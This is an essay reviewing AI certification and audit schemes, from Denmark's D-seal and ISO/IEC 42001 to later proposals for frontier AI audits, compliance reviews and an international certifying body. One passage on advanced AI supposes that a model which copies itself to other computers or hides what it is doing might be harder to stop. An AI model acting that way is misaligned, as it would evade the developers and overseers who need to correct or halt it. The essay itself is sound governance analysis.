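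Denmark's label for IT security and responsible use of data launched as the D-seal in September 2021, with the support of Denmark's main business associations and its consumer council. It covers much more than AI, including security, data management and algorithmic bias. Cihon et al. thought this breadth might encourage companies to consider these problems together, but would make compliance harder to achieve and to explain to customers. They also saw a conflict of interest, because one organisation would write the criteria, review the applications and carry out limited audits while depending on certification fees for its income.

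The main gap Cihon and colleagues found was that no programme certified a company's process for developing AI. Several, including Malta's, looked at the process while certifying something else. This gap matters because outsiders cannot observe how a company builds and tests its systems. They suggested learning from ISO 9001 and ISO 27001, its equivalent for information security, and mentioned early work on a similar standard for AI.

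That work became ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, which sets out how an organisation should run its AI activities. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and set objectives. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society. It then chooses controls for those risks, compares them with a list in the standard, and justifies leaving out any that are listed. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what has gone wrong. An outside body can certify that the organisation does all this, and normally checks again every year.

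ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to the general rules for bodies that audit and certify management systems. It covers, for example, what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. This addresses the concern in the paper about unqualified assessors, but some prominent certificates had already been issued. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced one in January 2025.

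These certificates are easy to misread. Each applies to a stated scope, which may be only part of a company. Amazon Web Services' certificate covered four named services when it was announced. The standard also sets no minimum accuracy or maximum level of bias, just as ISO 14001 sets no limit on pollution. The organisation decides which risks are acceptable, within the law. For the loan app, a certificate would show that the developer has a procedure for finding out whether women get worse advice and that somebody is responsible for acting on the answer, but it would not show that women get equally good advice.

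The certificate also does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. European Parliament Research says only harmonised European standards can do that. A European developer may therefore need to follow two AI management standards, one to satisfy customers worldwide and the other to satisfy the law.

The certificate at least addresses the right problem, because an auditor with access to a company's records can see whether it tested a system before release. But the certificate doesn't show how much the company changed to get it, as was also the case with ISO 14001.

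Researchers have hardly begun to measure such effects for AI. The seven programmes show that millions of people might take a free course while a national certification scheme attracts no applicants, but participation is weak evidence of conduct. King and colleagues had government pollution figures for both certified and uncertified factories. There are no comparable public figures on how AI developers test their systems or how often their products treat people unfairly. Where a scheme has only a few applicants, as Malta's does, a moderate effect might be undetectable even with good figures.

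## Certifying more advanced AI, and the paper's use in later proposals

AI developers replace their models much more often than factories replace their machinery, so a certificate for an AI system can soon describe something that nobody uses any more. Cihon and colleagues address this problem near the end of their paper, focusing mostly on "medium-term" AI, which falls between the systems of 2021 and the most advanced AI that people might eventually build. Because many attempts to predict the future of AI have failed, they look for the parts of a certification programme that should stay useful however the technology changes.

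Goals such as fairness should last, because they come from ethical principles that apply throughout society. Companies, executives and citizens will probably still be involved in AI. Cihon and colleagues therefore advise programmes to emphasise people and institutions, for example by requiring ethics training for developers. Developers with high ethical standards should be better prepared for problems that nobody foresaw when the criteria were written. For the loan app, requiring a senior person to answer for fairness would still make sense in two years, when a rule that names one fairness test may be obsolete.

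Such criteria make certificates more durable but less informative. The paper rates certificates for people as the least reliable kind, partly because moral character is hard to test. A programme could require ethics training for decades without anyone learning whether it changed how developers work.

Technical criteria still need updating, and updates are expensive, so they do not always happen. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts review the criteria on a fixed schedule, and that programmes set aside money for research on how to revise them. They also suggest a sunset provision, which would end a programme automatically unless somebody updated its criteria. Only the sunset provision penalises neglect, and a certifier that depends on fees could avoid the penalty by making token changes.

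AI research could also be certified. Universities already have boards that review experiments on human subjects, and Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had proposed similar boards for AI research. Cihon and colleagues want these boards to consider the effects on society as well as harm to research subjects. They acknowledge that it is hard to know which techniques will work well before the research is done. A board would often have to judge the researchers and their institution instead, which brings back the difficulty of assessing character.

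### AI that outperforms people

Cihon and colleagues argue that AI at or above human level in many domains "might not be a viable object of certification", because people could be unable to make the corrections that an assessment required.

This conflates whether an assessor can learn the truth about a system with whether anyone can still correct it. These questions can have different answers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and run it. The company cannot recall those copies, even if the model is much less capable than a person and assessors understand it perfectly. Another company might be able to switch off its model immediately, even though no assessor can predict what the model will do.

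The timing of an assessment also matters, because a developer can decide not to release a model that fails beforehand, but the same result a year later might come too late.

By 2026, AI models outperformed people in many domains, including parts of mathematics, but their developers could still stop them. AI models can therefore exceed human ability in many domains without leaving people powerless.

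Developers can stop today's models, but that is much weaker evidence that they could stop future ones. A model that could copy itself to other computers, or hide what it was doing, might be harder to stop. A developer also has to notice a problem and be willing to act. An outside certifier can withdraw a certificate, but it cannot halt a training run unless a law or contract gives it that power.

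A more immediate problem for assessors is checking what developers tell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out deception by the company about anything important. In January 2026 the top two levels were not yet feasible, and the best existing practice reached only the first. Assessors therefore lacked the methods and access they needed to check companies' claims fully, even while developers could still correct their models.

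### Trust between rivals

If people may eventually lose the ability to correct an AI system, certification has to happen before then. Cihon and colleagues propose certifying how the most advanced AI is developed, "while humans are still in command". The audience for certification would then include rival developers, who may be rushing because they think everyone else is.

Suppose two companies would each like to spend six months testing a new model, but each fears that the other will release first. If an assessor they both trust can confirm that both are testing, both can wait without that fear. This works only if each company prefers testing as long as its rival does the same. If one would rather release early while the other waits, learning that the other is waiting makes early release more tempting, so the companies need a penalty for early release as well as a certificate.

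*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why rivals might want such information. Some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. Evidence that a competitor has kept its safeguards could therefore help others keep theirs. But a reviewer who wrongly reported that one company had dropped a safeguard might give others an excuse to drop it too.

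National governments might also build the most advanced AI themselves because of its importance for security. For this case, Cihon and colleagues suggest international certification, perhaps modelled on the monitoring of biological, chemical and nuclear materials. They do not say who would inspect a government's project or what would happen if the project failed the inspection.

### Three later proposals

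Later proposals fill in many of these details. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an international body that would certify countries. Homewood and colleagues want third parties to check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules, and Brundage and colleagues propose a broader audit of each company. These reviewers and auditors would report conclusions instead of issuing a simple certificate, but outsiders could use the conclusions in much the same way. The table describes all three proposals in the 2021 paper's terms.

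| | Trager and colleagues | Homewood and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A country's regulation of AI | A company's compliance with its own safety framework | A company's safety and security claims, systems and practices |
| Applicant | The country's government | The company | The company |
| Assessor | A new International AI Organization | An outside firm, or several together | An independent, accredited auditor |
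| Certifier | The same organisation | None; the reviewer reports findings | None; the auditor reports conclusions and a level of assurance |
| Audience | Other countries deciding whether to trade | The company's board and staff, customers, governments and rivals | Users, policymakers, investors and insurers |

### Certifying countries

The International AI Organization would develop minimum standards with national regulators. It would then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The idea comes partly from aviation, where a United Nations agency audits how well countries oversee air safety, and the United States can keep out airlines from countries that fall short.

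Under one version of the standards, each country would license frontier developers, their largest models and big data centres. As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence for models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. They expect regulators to adjust this figure as algorithms become more efficient, so their scheme also needs a way to update its technical criteria.

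The organisation would certify countries rather than companies, because inspecting a company could expose valuable technical secrets. Governments with leading AI companies might refuse to admit foreign inspectors, but their own regulators could inspect the companies and pass on less information. A country without a capable regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies. However, a country's certificate reveals little about any particular AI system, and a competent regulator can still miss a company that breaks the rules.

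Many international agreements are hard to enforce because each country would rather leave the burden of punishing violators to others. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a country to enforce the trade restrictions in order to get and keep its own certificate. They admit that this would take more political will to set up and could collapse if a large market left.

Trager and colleagues cite the success of two international bodies. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when countries founded the aviation agency, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But aircraft also improved greatly over those 75 years, so the agency's own contribution is unclear. The other body, the Financial Action Task Force, sets rules against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This shows that pressure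 can get countries to adopt rules, but not that money laundering fell, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure. If it did not fall, the scheme would be an example of means-ends decoupling.

The proposal also excludes AI built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, the case that worried Cihon and colleagues most in their discussion of governments. Trager and colleagues expect slower progress there and hope that civilian rules will be a useful trial.

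### Checking whether companies keep their promises

By May 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Homewood and colleagues, who include Schuett, begin from the same information asymmetry as the 2021 paper. They add that a company's directors, senior managers and other staff may not know whether it follows its framework. An outside review could therefore be useful even if the public never saw it.

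Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. A compliance review can prevent symbol-substance decoupling, where a company doesn't follow the rules it claims to follow, but does little about means-ends decoupling, where it follows the rules without achieving their purpose. The company also writes the criteria it is reviewed against, so it can make promises vague enough to keep easily. They warn that reviews of such promises could become "mere box-ticking exercises".

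No type of reviewer has all the necessary skills. The four largest accounting firms have experience with compliance and confidential information but know little about frontier AI. Specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test advanced models but had never carried out compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two, though sharing responsibility may make it harder to tell who is to blame for a mistake.

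In the least demanding of the three versions they describe, an accounting firm would read public documents and other high-level descriptions of how the company governs itself. The company would announce that a review had taken place, but it could keep the result private and would not have to delay anything if it failed. This meets few of the conditions that management research had identified for accurate certification, because the reviewer would see little evidence of actual practice and failure might have no consequences for the company. The review could be a sensible trial run, but outsiders should not treat it as assurance.

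The most ambitious version gives reviewers internal documents, staff interviews and technical information. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in important areas. This would be much more informative but riskier, since reviewers could leak secrets that help someone steal a model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions such as tracking which files reviewers open and limiting what each reviewer can see.

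Employees may keep quiet in interviews because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the company's success. They may also behave better when they know a review is coming. Reviewing a company around the release of a new model could make use of this, because staff would be most careful when mistakes matter most.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge a company against regulations and industry best practices as well as its own promises. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

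They would also cover systems that the company uses internally, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, and a certificate for products alone would miss that harm. Cihon and colleagues found in 2021 that no programme certified how a company develops AI, and assessing the whole organisation partly fills that gap.

The proposal handles changing technology more strictly than the 2021 paper did. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they recommend that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when an important one no longer holds. A lapse would end only that conclusion about that company, whereas a sunset provision ends a whole programme whose criteria are out of date. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and incidents as they happened,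 and use software to monitor the rest.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. These rules address the weakness that Edelman found in online trust seals, where the certifier depended on fees from the websites it judged. Brundage and colleagues do not settle who should pay for AI audits, but they call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

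Demand remains a problem, as it was for Malta's programme. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, and clarify what insurance must cover. A government contract could give a company a reason to accept an audit even if ordinary users never read the result.

### How much should the law require?

The EU's AI Act will make some form of assessment compulsory for high-risk uses from December 2027, though most developers will assess themselves. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, concluded that making certification compulsory for every AI system would be impractical. Some people it consulted wanted licences for high-risk general-purpose models, while others feared that licensing would protect established companies from new competitors.

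Limiting compulsory audits to frontier developers would address the first concern, because there are few such developers, but would only partly address the second. Homewood and colleagues note that some costs of a review are the same however narrow it is, so a small company may struggle to pay them. A rule that applied only above a certain level of capability would spare most newcomers, but it would still burden those trying to catch up with the leaders.

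### The 2021 paper's place in this work

These proposals resemble *AI Certification*, but there is little sign that they were based on it. Trager and colleagues do not cite it, although they cite a different paper by Schuett from the same year. Homewood and colleagues do not cite it either, despite Schuett's involvement. The similarities may owe more to shared sources. All three works cite *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Brundage and many others on how developers could prove their claims to outsiders.

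The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* includes a summary of *AI Certification*, but Schuett, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the summary, so it is not evidence of independent interest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) both list Trager and colleagues' proposal for certifying countries among their references.

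The three later proposals have overlapping contributors. Trager, Harack and Homewood all contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Brundage also worked on the compliance-review paper. The shared conclusion that outsiders should check AI companies is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached it.

The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) uses Akerlof's lemons argument to propose a label for AI that serves the public interest. A developer would first assess itself, partly as a learning exercise, and an accredited independent body would then decide whether to certify it. The Forum also addresses who should choose the criteria when people disagree, a question that Cihon and colleagues left open. It wants a non-profit organisation to run the scheme, with half its representation from the Global South and perhaps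 only a symbolic role for industry and governments. This might make the label more credible to the public but less attractive to the companies that would have to apply.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) compares existing schemes, as the 2021 paper did. It scores ten of them, including IEEE's programme and the AI Act, on eight dimensions chosen in advance. Each score has a confidence level, which the 2021 ratings lacked.
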